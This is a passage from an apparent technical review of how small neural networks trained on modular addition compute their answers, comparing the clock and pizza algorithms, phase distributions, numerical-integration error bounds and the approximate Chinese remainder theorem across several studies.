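3. Average over φ. As φ goes once round the circle, so does θ, whatever a, b and ε are. The average contribution of a neuron is therefore
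 (1/2π) ∫ ReLU(2D cos θ) · cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)) dθ, taken over a full turn.

4. Move D out of the integral. ReLU lets positive factors through unchanged, so a positive D simply comes out. If D is negative, replace θ by θ + π. This reverses the sign of cos θ and leaves the other cosine as it was. Both cases give
 (|D|/π) ∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)) dθ.

5. Work out the integral. Split the second cosine into cos 2θ · cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a+b−c)). The sine part cancels between θ and −θ. ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and over that range the integral of cos θ cos 2θ is ⅔.

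The average contribution of a neuron to the logit of c is therefore

(2/3π) · |cos((w(a−b) − ε)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

If ε = 0 for all neurons, this is the pizza formula. If ε is spread evenly round the circle, the factor with the absolute value averages 2/π for every pair of inputs, and the result is

(4/3π²) · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock formula. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, prove this second case directly, for independent random phases, and arrive at the same constant.

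The pair (45, 19) shows how the averaging helps. At f = 17 the two numbers are almost opposite each other, and neurons with equal phases give a factor of only 0.03. For neurons whose phases are half a turn apart, the cosine in the factor becomes a sine, so the same pair gets a factor of almost 1, but pairs with a = b get a factor of 0. In a network with equal numbers of both kinds, the factor stays between 0.50 and 0.71 for every pair. With four evenly spaced values of ε, it stays between 0.60 and 0.65, which is already close to a clock.

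There is also a continuous range between the two formulas. If ε is spread evenly over only part of the circle, the factor takes intermediate values:

| Range of ε | Factor when a = b | Factor for opposite numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| −45° to 45° | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| −90° to 90° | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| −135° to 135° | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Full circle | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A single circle can therefore behave halfway between a pizza and a clock, so an intermediate distance irrelevance value does not have to come from a mix of separate clock and pizza circles.

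### What the result requires of the neurons

Step 4 uses a special property of ReLU, but other functions can also work if changing the sign of the input does more than change the sign of the output. Tanh fails this condition. Moving θ by half a turn reverses a tanh neuron's output but leaves cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)) unchanged, so the contributions cancel in pairs and sum to zero. Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained networks with 2,000 neurons, no attention and p = 113. With ReLU or squaring, the networks generalized well at a suitable weight decay. With tanh they did very poorly on unseen pairs, and with no non-linear function they hardly learned even the training pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the squared term in a function's expansion near zero, which tanh lacks. ReLU has no such expansion because of its kink at zero, but the kink has the same effect.

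The input weights may not be cosine-shaped. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that trained ReLU networks learn something closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. In hand-built networks tested over 40 random seeds and several widths, square-wave input weights gave the highest accuracy with ReLU at every width, while cosine weights gave the highest accuracy with squaring.

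There is a simple reason why square waves suit ReLU. If s and t are the two waves, each either +1 or −1, then

ReLU(s + t) = ½ (1 + s)(1 + t).

The neuron multiplies its two inputs exactly, and the average over independent phases is again proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). But the same change would break a pizza circuit. With equal phases and a = b, the two waves coincide and the neuron outputs a square wave, which contains no wave at twice its frequency for the output weights to use. This happens at every frequency, so adding circles would not help. The finding about square waves therefore modifies the simple neuron in networks with separate weights for a and b, but it cannot apply unchanged to networks that add their inputs first.

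The assumption about output phases has better support. Wang and colleagues approximate early training, when all weights are small, for a smooth activation function. In this approximation, each frequency in each neuron develops independently, and any mismatch between φ + ψ and the output phase shrinks towards zero. When they tested the approximation on 50 neurons with p = 7, about half the neurons developed a main frequency, and the approximation predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of these. They also saw the phases line up in trained ReLU networks.

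Shifting φ forward and ψ back by the same angle changes neither Wang and colleagues' equations nor the distribution of the random initial weights. In a network with separate weights for a and b, training should therefore leave ε as evenly spread as it was at the start, which is the condition for the clock formula. This would account for the concatenating networks, although Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

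### How few neurons are enough

A real layer has a few hundred neurons, so the unwanted terms cancel only partly. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error for random phases and prove that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. For p = 59, however, the bound guarantees nothing until the layer has nearly 600 million neurons, because the proof has to cover the worst case, in which all neurons share one frequency and the right answer leads its neighbour by less than 1 per cent. The proof therefore does not explain how 512 neurons can be enough.

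Part of the explanation is that trained phases are well balanced. In a pizza, the leftover terms rotate with φ, 2φ, 3φ, 4φ and higher even multiples, so they cancel if the cosines and sines of these multiples average zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that the averages for the first four multiples were all close to zero in a trained ReLU network with p = 23 and 512 neurons. The neurons were also nearly equal in size, so no small group dominated the sum. The paper compares this to a majority vote, in which the errors of individual neurons offset each other.

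Yip and colleagues studied the same cancellation by analyzing the integral that the neurons approximate. Their main network has constant attention, so its neurons have equal phases and the pizza formula applies. They interpret its ReLU layer as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, the curve's value at that point gives its height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width.

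To check this reading, they derived a limit on the error from the weights alone. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so inside a rectangle the curve can depart from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues then compared it with the actual error, which they found by trying all the inputs. Both figures are shares of the integral's average size:

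| Frequency | Actual error | Bound from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The bound uses only the phases and sizes of the neurons, so it provides evidence that a fit to the logits, which depends only on the layer's outputs, could not. A layer with its phases bunched together, or with output phases unrelated to the input phases, would fail the test even if its outputs happened to match the formula. A bound below 100 per cent therefore supports the explanation of how the neurons produce the outputs.

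The bound is still more than ten times the actual error for every frequency. An error of 50 per cent would easily be enough to change the network's answer, so the bound does not prove that the network adds correctly. It also covers only the main wave in each neuron. Yip and colleagues say they could not find a computationally efficient way to account for crowded and sparse stretches of the circle offsetting each other.

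That offsetting seems to matter a great deal. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. They are almost as irregular as the gaps between phases chosen independently at random, which would have a standard deviation about equal to the mean. With about 116 neurons, as here, random phases and equal weights would typically give an error of roughly 20 per cent, but the trained network's error is 5 per cent. Training has apparently matched the widths of the rectangles to their positions, which can't be seen from the phases alone.

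The other networks gave mostly similar results. Of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. In 78 of the 100, the output phases closely followed the doubled input phases at every main frequency. The team also computed integration errors for the 358 circles in those 100 networks. For 82 per cent of the circles, all the errors were below 0.1, compared with an average size of 0.85 for the integral itself. The team did not compute these errors for the other 51 networks, so the result covers only the two-thirds of networks in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched.

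### Clock-like logits from equal phases

Yip and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the logits of the same pizza network. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though the network's constant attention just adds its inputs.

They resolved the puzzle by splitting ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = ½|x| + ½x. For the part of the logits that comes from the absolute value, the order reverses: the pizza formula explains 99 per cent and the clock formula 85. The linear half of the main wave averages out, but the linear half also passes on the weak wave at twice the frequency that most neurons carry. This second wave has a phase of about 2φ + π, and the output weights turn it into the correction that companion circles supply, a multiple of

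−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

In the right proportion, this correction makes the pizza's factor nearly constant. For example, subtracting 0.42 cos(w(a−b)) from |cos(w(a−b)/2)| leaves a value between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair (a, b).

With squares in place of absolute values, the correction can be exact. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) builds a ReLU network on an identity that reads, in the present notation,

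cos(w(a+b)) = ½ [(cos wa + cos wb)² − (sin wa + sin wb)² − (cos 2wa + cos 2wb)].

Every bracket is symmetric in a and b, and the last bracket is the wave at twice the frequency. The construction replaces each square with eight ReLU pieces, which keeps the error in the square below about 2 per cent. It needs 36p neurons, or 2,124 for p = 59. So a network that only adds its inputs can closely approximate the clock's logits if it has a second circle at twice the frequency.

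This also helps explain why Zhong and colleagues' pizza formula fitted Model A so well. They fitted it after reducing the embedding to one circle at a time, which removes any companion wave. Model A was also trained with much stronger weight decay than Yip and colleagues used (2 versus 0.01), which may have weakened its companion waves. A high distance irrelevance can come from neurons with widely spread phase differences or from neurons with equal phases and a strong second wave. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the weights or pre-activations.

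## Do both follow an approximate Chinese remainder theorem?

A single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, whichever formula its neurons produce, so a network has to combine several. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all combine their circles by the same scheme, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem (aCRT). The exact theorem helps only when the modulus splits into suitable factors.

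### The exact theorem

Suppose p = 91 = 7 × 13, and a number c between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers in this range that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87. Those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists, so c = 10. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees exactly one such number for every pair of remainders, provided the factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

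Remainders also add. The numbers 45 and 56 leave remainders of 3 and 0 on division by 7, and 6 and 4 on division by 13. Their sum therefore leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 with those remainders is again 10, which matches 45 + 56 − 91 = 10.

Each of the two lists is a coset, the set of all numbers that share a remainder on division by a factor of the modulus. A circle can represent cosets exactly. At p = 91 and f = 13, each number is 13/91 = 1/7 of a turn on from the one before, so its position depends only on its remainder on division by 7. The circle has 7 slots with 13 numbers in each. At f = 7 there are 13 slots with 7 numbers in each. Adding the clock logits of the two circles gives

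cos(2π(a+b−c)/7) + cos(2π(a+b−c)/13),

which reaches 2 only if c has both remainders right. The next-best candidates score 1.89. Two coarse circles thus give a lead of 0.11, nearly fifty times the lead from one circle with 91 separate slots.

### Step sizes and approximate cosets

The modulus 59 is prime, so no two numbers share a slot at any frequency, and the exact theorem can't split the problem into smaller moduli. McCracken and colleagues relax the requirement so that numbers only need to be in nearby slots.

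At frequency f, the number a is in slot fa (mod p). Adding the step size d to a number moves it forward one slot, so d is the inverse of f modulo p. For p = 59 and f = 15, the step size is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60 = 59 + 1. A neuron whose cosine has frequency 15 and peaks at a responds at 99 per cent of full strength to a+4 and a−4, and at 98 per cent to a+8 and a−8. At a+1 the cosine is close to zero, and a+2 is almost opposite a on the circle. If f and p share a factor, both are divided by their greatest common divisor before the inverse is taken.

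The step size also makes it possible to compare neurons of different frequencies. Plotted against 0, 1, 2, 3, the response of a neuron with f = 15 looks jagged. Plotted in the order 0, 4, 8, and so on to 56, 1, 5, it is a single smooth wave. McCracken and colleagues call this change of order remapping. In symbols, it replaces h(x) = cos(2πfx/p) by

g(x) = h(dx) = cos(2πfdx/p) = cos(2πx/p),

so every neuron ends up with frequency 1. (The formula in McCracken and colleagues' preprint has the inverse of d where d should be, which would not give frequency 1.)

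An approximate coset is a run of numbers that these steps reach from a number c:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

Comparing the moduli 66 and 67 shows how close an approximate coset is to a true one. With p = 66 and frequency f = 11, numbers that differ by 6 share a slot and get exactly the same response. With p = 67 and the same frequency, they are in neighbouring slots, and a neuron near its peak responds to them almost equally.

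### From neurons to an answer

McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron links approximate cosets of the inputs to an approximate coset of the answer. For example, if a neuron with f = 15 has cosines that peak at a = 10 and b = 20, its output weight peaks at c = 30. The inputs 14 and 24 are each one step of 4 from the peaks, and the neuron fires at 99 per cent of its maximum. Their sum, 38, is two steps from 30 and has 98 per cent of the largest output weight. Because the steps on the inputs add up to the steps on the answer, a neuron that fires strongly raises the logits of a run of numbers that contains the right one. Later layers receive weighted sums of such responses.

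The theorem holds when a neuron fires strongly, but its wording covers every case in which the neuron fires at all, and that broader claim is much weaker. If x and y are the angles of the two cosines, the pre-activation is 2 cos((x+y)/2) cos((x−y)/2), which is positive for half of all pairs. In half of those cases, x+y is more than a quarter turn from the peak, so the neuron's weight for the right answer is negative. These cases supply 29 per cent of the neuron's total output. The statement holds for them only because the definition lets an approximate coset stretch round the whole circle. McCracken and colleagues remark that every sinusoidal function satisfies it. A single neuron therefore does not reliably indicate the answer, and the scheme depends on frequency clusters, each consisting of all the neurons in a layer that share a frequency.

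The scheme itself has three steps.

1. Take a number of random frequencies that grows in proportion to the logarithm of p.

2. For each frequency, build periodic neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.

3. Add the outputs of all the neurons and choose the candidate with the highest total.

Model A's three main circles illustrate the last step. Its circle at f = 44 is the same as one at f = 15 run backwards, and McCracken and colleagues use the lower number. If the answer is 5, the nearest numbers on each circle are these:

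| Frequency | Step size | 5 and its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 56, 1, 5, 9, 13 |
| 17 | 7 | 50, 57, 5, 12, 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 24, 44, 5, 25, 45 |

Only 5 is on all three lists, much as only 10 was on both lists for 91. But a network scores every candidate instead of listing five. Under the clock formula, each circle gives a positive score to 29 of the 59 candidates, and nine candidates score above zero on all three circles, namely 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, 25, 29, 40 and 44. The network therefore has to choose by total score, which is 3 for 5 and 1.94 for both 25 and 44. The approximate version of the theorem thus ranks candidates, while the exact theorem eliminates them. Nanda and colleagues had already described this ranking as interference between waves. McCracken and colleagues add the link to cosets, the claim that the same account covers every architecture, and an estimate of how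 many circles a network needs.

### How many frequencies suffice

A wrong candidate may be close to the right answer on one circle, but each additional random frequency puts it at an unpredictable position on another circle. Each added circle therefore reduces the chance that the candidate is close on all of them by a constant factor. Since there are p − 1 wrong candidates to rule out, the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of p.

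McCracken and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose a network has m random frequencies of equal strength, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every other candidate by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The probability refers to the draw of frequencies. Once they are fixed, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs. For p = 59 and a margin of δ = 0.1, the denominator is 2.45. With ρ = 0.5 the numerator is 8.16, so m must exceed 3.33 and four frequencies suffice. With ρ = 0.9 the numerator rises to 11.37, m must exceed 4.65, and five suffice. At larger moduli the requirement hardly grows:

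| Modulus | Frequencies for ρ = 0.5 | Frequencies for ρ = 0.9 | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 113 | 4 | 6 | 56 |
| 977 | 6 | 7 | 488 |
| 4,013 | 7 | 9 | 2,006 |

The networks of Nanda and colleagues and of Yip and colleagues, most of which use three to five frequencies, are in the same range.

The derivation is partly heuristic, since it replaces the cosine by a parabola and treats the frequencies as if they could take any value. Counting cases at p = 59 shows that two random frequencies reach the required margin in 41 per cent of draws, and three reach it in more than 80 per cent. So for this p the formula gives one or two more frequencies than necessary.

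A more serious limitation is that it models every cluster by the clock formula, in which a cluster's strength is the same for all pairs of inputs. In a pizza, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| weakens different circles for different pairs. For the pair (45, 19), Model A's three main circles give a lead of 0.07, but a margin of 0.1 would require a lead of 0.3. The bound applies to a pizza only if something else, such as companion circles, evens out the factor.

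The analogy with the exact theorem is also looser than the shared logarithm suggests. The exact theorem never needs more than log₂ n remainders, because a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, and McCracken and colleagues point to this similarity. But their networks learned about 4.5 frequencies on average for both 89, which is prime, and 91, which has two prime factors. The number of wrong answers the network must separate from the correct one determines the number of frequencies, and the factors of the modulus seem to matter little.

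### Replacing neurons by sine waves

The strongest evidence for the simple neuron comes from experiments in which McCracken and colleagues fitted sine waves to the pre-activations of trained networks, replaced the real values with the fitted ones and measured the accuracy again. They tested transformers and networks without attention, each with one to four layers of neurons, over a grid of ten learning rates and weight decays from 0.001 down to 0.00000001. They tested ten networks at each grid point, with different seeds and training pairs, and the point passed only if all ten still answered every question correctly.

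In networks without attention, a large part of the grid passed in every layer using only cosines in a and cosines in b. In transformers, the first layer passed the same test, but later layers also needed waves in a+b. A good fit alone could miss a small but essential part of a neuron's behaviour. The replacement removes everything the fit does not capture, so passing the test shows that whatever the fit missed was not essential. However, the test keeps the trained output weights, so it confirms how neurons respond to the inputs but not how their outputs combine into an answer.

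Simple neurons also describe wide networks better than narrow ones. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each type at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, with p = 59. At 512 neurons, many pre-activations contained a visible second frequency, which faded as the width grew. Models A and B, the networks that started the dispute, have 512 neurons, so simple neurons describe them least accurately.

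The distribution of the phases is less clear. In one cluster of 14 neurons with frequency 21, the pairs of phases for a and b formed an even grid, as we would expect if different neurons covered different approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues saw such grids only about half the time and do not know why the other clusters look irregular.

A network trained with p = 91 shows the difference from the exact theorem. Its four clusters had frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. Adding 2 to both inputs shifted each cluster's contribution to the logits by about 4, as the scheme requires, though a cluster of only four neurons did so poorly. The frequencies 35 and 42 share the factor 7 with the modulus, so their circles have 13 slots each and reveal only the remainder on division by 13. Because no circle gives the remainder on division by 7, the exact theorem would leave seven candidates, which the network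 has to separate using the approximate cosets of f = 25 and f = 8.

### The released clock and pizza networks

McCracken and colleagues also re-examined Models A and B. In Model A, the cluster with f = 15 raises the logits of numbers about four apart, and a neuron active at *a* is also active at *a*+4 and *a*−4. After remapping, its neurons look like simple neurons. Model B's clusters show the same kind of pattern in the logits.

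This comparison relies on plots of a few neurons and clusters, and its result was predictable. The clock and pizza formulas both contain cos(w(a+b−c)), and the values of c that make this term large always form an approximate coset around the right answer. Zhong and colleagues' fit of more than 99 per cent for the pizza formula already implied that Model A would show this pattern. Finding it confirms that the two networks share this term, which nobody disputed, but provides no evidence about the factor that distinguishes them.

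The same preprint attributes the lines and looping curves that Zhong and colleagues could not explain to plotting principal components from different circles against each other. In the network with frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42, the two largest principal components of the embeddings both had frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gave a circle. Plotting a component with frequency 35 against one with frequency 8 gave a looping curve.

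That explains the shapes, but probably not why so many networks failed the test for circular embeddings. The test examines each component separately, so a pure wave passes no matter which component it is plotted against. The networks that failed must have had components that mixed several waves, and looping curves in a network with pure components do not explain that mixing.

### Growth with the modulus

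If the number of circles follows the logarithm of the modulus, it should rise slowly and similarly in every architecture. McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention at moduli from 3 to 4,999, and clock and pizza transformers at moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the average number of frequencies very well in all three kinds of network. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a later workshop paper by the same five researchers, reports nearly identical constants for clocks and pizzas.

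Between p = 59 and p = 4,013, the logarithm doubles while half the modulus grows 68-fold, so the measurements clearly rule out growth in proportion to the modulus. They are less useful for establishing an exact law, because the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and network width all changed along with the modulus. The preprint also reports that wider and deeper networks learn fewer frequencies at the same modulus.

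The theorem shows that a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough for a certain margin. More frequencies would give a larger margin, so the theorem doesn't predict that networks will use only a logarithmic number, and something else in training must limit how many they use.

### Networks that use all frequencies, or only one

The largest possible lead per circle requires every frequency. At p = 59, each cosine averages −1/58 over the 58 wrong candidates, so m circles of unit strength give those candidates an average score of −m/58. The right answer scores m, so its lead over the best of them is at most m × 59/58. It reaches this limit only when all the wrong candidates score the same, which requires all 29 frequencies at equal strength. The right answer then scores 29 and every other candidate −½, a lead of 1.02 per circle, compared with 0.35 for Model A's three frequencies. This is a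 simplified version of the maximum-margin theorem by Morwani and colleagues, who measure the margin relative to the size of the weights.

Some trained networks do use all the frequencies, about p/2 of them for modulus p. These networks receive one-hot inputs, in which each number is a row of zeros with a single 1, and pass them to one layer of neurons without an embedding table. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this result at moduli from 59 to 66. They found that adding a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons cut the number of frequencies to a handful. They were the first to identify this drop, and they write that they do not know why it occurs.

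The first step of the scheme fails for one-hot networks, because p/2 does not grow logarithmically with p. McCracken and colleagues limit the logarithmic claim to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one layer of neurons. That limit is reasonable, but it came from observation, and the theory does not explain why adding a trainable embedding should change the preferred solution so drastically.

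Networks with a single frequency are another exception, because the aCRT combines frequencies and they have only one. McCracken and colleagues report that training occasionally finds such networks, but only at the edge of the range of training settings. The right answer led by an average of 2.82 in these networks, and by more in networks with more frequencies. Neighbouring candidates on one circle are almost tied, so a single-frequency network needs very large weights to separate them. These networks are rare and fragile, but they show that a trained network can solve modular addition without the aCRT.

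### Waves in a+b

Transformers need waves in a+b in their later layers, and these waves are second-order terms. Simple neurons are first-order, while second-order neurons contain cos(w(a+b)), which the clock computes by multiplication. McCracken and colleagues found first-order neurons, second-order neurons and mixtures of the two in the deeper layers. Under some training settings, nearly all neurons in the second layer were first-order, but these settings covered only a small part of the grid.

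Second-order neurons are compatible with approximate cosets. A neuron that responds to cos(w(a+b) + φ) fires exactly when the answer is in one half of the circle, which first-order neurons do only as a group. However, second-order neurons limit the claim that simple neurons describe the whole network. That claim holds for the first layer of a transformer but only partly for the rest.

The preprint suggests that first-order neurons in later layers act like an error-correcting code, because they repeat the first layer's work and increase the correct answer's margin. This is consistent with the results, since deeper networks learned fewer frequencies but had larger margins and lower error. The preprint presents the explanation as an interpretation and a conjecture.

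The workshop paper bases its unification on these two kinds of neuron. Both clock and pizza transformers have first-order neurons in the first layer, which the paper calls the pizza motif, and second-order terms in later layers and in the logits, which it calls the clock motif. On this view, the clock and the pizza are stages of one computation. Zhong and colleagues' clock, in contrast, multiplies in the attention step, before any neuron acts.

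The paper supports this with the geometry of the clusters. In both kinds of transformer, the phases lie along the diagonal a = b, so each neuron has equal phases for its two inputs. The paper also compares the learned shapes using persistent homology, a method that detects loops and holes in a cloud of points. Equal phases are a much more specific finding than the aCRT, which permits any phases. If they hold for trainable attention, first-layer neurons in those transformers also follow the pizza pattern.

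### Cosets in other groups

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use cosets or approximate cosets for every group, meaning every set of operations that one can combine and undo. They started from *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, in which Stander, Yu and colleagues found that networks combine rearrangements of five or six objects using circuits built on cosets. Modular addition is among the simplest groups and rearrangements are among the most complex, so it would be notable if networks used exact or approximate cosets for both.

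Follow-up work extended the idea to other groups. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports that networks trained to combine the rotations and reflections of a polygon split the problem into a logarithmic number of parts and combine the results linearly at the logits. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) found a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem in networks trained on groups that behave like several modular additions side by side.

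A rival account describes networks by irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that multiply the way the group's elements combine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* that training leads networks to learn these representations for any finite group. For modular addition, the relevant representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, and small rotations are the steps that define an approximate coset. The two accounts therefore describe the same circles, and experiments on modular addition alone cannot distinguish them.

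### What the scheme rules out

The aCRT excludes some ways of adding. A network could place the numbers along a line, add them as ordinary numbers and subtract 59 whenever the total is 59 or more. It could also memorize the addition table. Neither method needs periodic neurons, so the replacement experiments are evidence against both in the networks that passed.

Almost any network with periodic neurons fits the scheme, including clocks and pizzas, networks with equal or scattered phases, and networks whose neurons compute square waves or cosines. About a quarter of the networks trained at p = 91 contained what McCracken and colleagues call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several frequencies and resemble half a wave after remapping. These neurons don't fit earlier models, which assume whole-number frequencies, but they satisfy the definition of approximate cosets.

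Over 100,000 seeds, networks at p = 91 had no preference for frequencies that share a factor with the modulus and so produce exact cosets, and their frequencies were as evenly distributed as at the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues count this as strong evidence that networks do the same thing in both cases. They also count the opposite result at p = 66, where networks did prefer such frequencies, as strong evidence for the aCRT. If the aCRT is compatible with both outcomes, neither is a strong test of it.

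The pattern of a network's mistakes would be a better test of whether clocks and pizzas share this scheme. Suppose an experimenter deletes the circle at f = 17 from a network that also has circles at f = 3 and f = 15. If the network is a clock, its highest-scoring wrong answers should be 20 away from the right one for every pair of inputs, because numbers 20 apart are one step apart on the f = 3 circle and five steps apart on the f = 15 circle. In a pizza, the strength of each circle varies with a−b. When a and b are nearly opposite on the f = 3 circle, the f = 15 circle dominates, and the highest-scoring wrong answers should be only 4 away. Mistakes at other distances would count against the shared scheme, and a switch between 20 and 4 would reveal a difference that the scheme leaves out.

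## Do networks with trainable attention compute the clock?

In the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, attention turns each pair of numbers into the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)) before any neuron acts. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined what the neurons receive in networks with trainable attention, and found the pizza's summed vectors instead. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

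Their main evidence concerns the pre-activations of the first layer of neurons. That is the right place to test Zhong and colleagues' account of attention, but the network's later computation could still produce clock-like logits.

### A ring, a disc or a torus

For each pair (a, b), the pre-activations of a frequency cluster of 100 neurons define a point in a 100-dimensional space. The 3,481 pairs form a cloud of points whose shape shows what information is available to the cluster.

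In a clock circuit, every pre-activation would have the form cos(w(a+b) + φ). All pairs with the same answer would map to the same point, so the cloud would shrink to 59 points on a ring.

Simple neurons give a different shape. Expanding the two cosines of a simple neuron gives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) = cos φ cos wa − sin φ sin wa + cos ψ cos wb − sin ψ sin wb.

Each neuron's phases are fixed, so the inputs enter only through the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The cluster's cloud therefore fits into four dimensions, however many neurons the cluster has. The first two numbers trace a circle as a varies, and the other two trace a circle as b varies. Together the two circles form a torus, shaped like the surface of a ring doughnut.

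If φ = ψ in every neuron, the expression shortens to

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Now only the two coordinates of E_a + E_b matter. This sum is twice the pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs it fills a flat disc. The disc is a projection of the torus, obtained by adding the torus's first coordinate to its third and its second to its fourth. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the result is a disc when the phases are equal and a torus otherwise.

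The projection loses information. With p = 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different answers, 8 and 10, and are separate points on the torus, but both land on the centre of the disc.

Real phases are never exactly equal, and the shape of the cloud changes with the differences between them, ε = ψ − φ. If the phases φ spread evenly round the circle, the two largest principal components of the cloud account for a share (1 + R)/2 of its variance, where R is the length of the average of the vectors (cos ε, sin ε) over the neurons. Equal phases give R = 1, so these two components account for all the variance. When the phase differences are evenly scattered, R = 0 and the variance divides equally among four components.

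### Four designs and two released networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four kinds of network, all with p = 59 and a single table of 128-dimensional embeddings:

- an adding network, which passes E_a + E_b straight to the neurons;
- a concatenating network, which joins E_a and E_b into one vector of 256 values;
- a transformer with constant attention, the supposed pizza;
- a transformer with trainable attention, the supposed clock.

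The networks without attention are reference points because the shapes of their representations are known in advance. A network that adds the two input vectors must produce a disc, while one that concatenates them can produce a torus.

For the two transformers, the team took the trained pizza and clock models that Zhong and colleagues had released and computed the principal components of one frequency cluster from each (f = 17 for the pizza, f = 21 for the clock). In both, as in the adding network, the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. In the concatenating network, four components explained about 25 per cent each.

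The shape of the released clock's cluster rules out the clock algorithm, because the cluster filled a disc and pairs with the same answer did not collapse to a point. The percentage alone would not rule it out, since a ring also fits into two dimensions. By the formula above, a share of 99 per cent also means that the phases typically differ by at most about 11.5 degrees, or two of the 59 slots, if they are otherwise well spread.

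For every pair (a, b), the team also added up the post-ReLU outputs of all neurons in each cluster. In the concatenating network, the total was nearly the same for every pair. In the other three designs, including the released clock, it was highest where a = b and fell as a and b moved apart. The team infers that the logits must also depend on a−b, since the output weights are the same for every pair. This does not follow, because Yip and colleagues' pizza network had equal phases and still produced clock-like logits.

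### The phases of 703 networks per design

Two released networks are too few to show what usually happens, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design, with one layer of neurons and different random seeds. For each neuron, they found the pair (a, b) that gives the largest activation. A simple neuron peaks where both of its cosines peak, so if the cosines have equal phases, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. Because activations are noisy, they also calculated each neuron's centre of mass, which is the average position weighted by how strongly the neuron responds.

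In the adding networks, all neurons were on the diagonal, while in the concatenating networks they were spread over the whole square of pairs. In both transformers, the neurons were close to the diagonal, though slightly more spread out when attention was trainable.

The transformer's design favours this outcome. Attention sends both vectors through the same matrices, so a and b reach the neurons with the same phase unless something treats the two positions differently. With constant attention, only the skip connection treats them differently. Trainable attention has more freedom because one head could attend to a and another to b, which would give the two numbers separate weights, as concatenation does. Experiments show that trained networks make very little use of this freedom.

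To put numbers on the differences, the team used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when both come from the same distribution. The appendix gives these values:

| Designs compared | Largest activation | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.0338 | 0.0210 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.0968 | 0.0583 |
| Adding and trainable attention | 0.1239 | 0.0689 |
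| Trainable attention and concatenating | 0.1723 | 0.1947 |
| Constant attention and concatenating | 0.1987 | 0.2126 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.2889 | 0.2614 |

The two kinds of attention are clearly the closest pair. The team's permutation tests show that their phase distributions still differ by more than chance would explain, but with 20,000 sampled points per design, the tests can detect even tiny differences.

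The comparison with the reference networks is less one-sided. Measured by largest activation, networks with trainable attention are 0.12 from the adding design and 0.17 from the concatenating design. The main text says the adding networks and both transformers are nearly the same, but the appendix, which discusses other measurements, says the transformers are "far from vector addition". The table is better evidence that the two transformers are similar to each other than that either is the same as plain addition.

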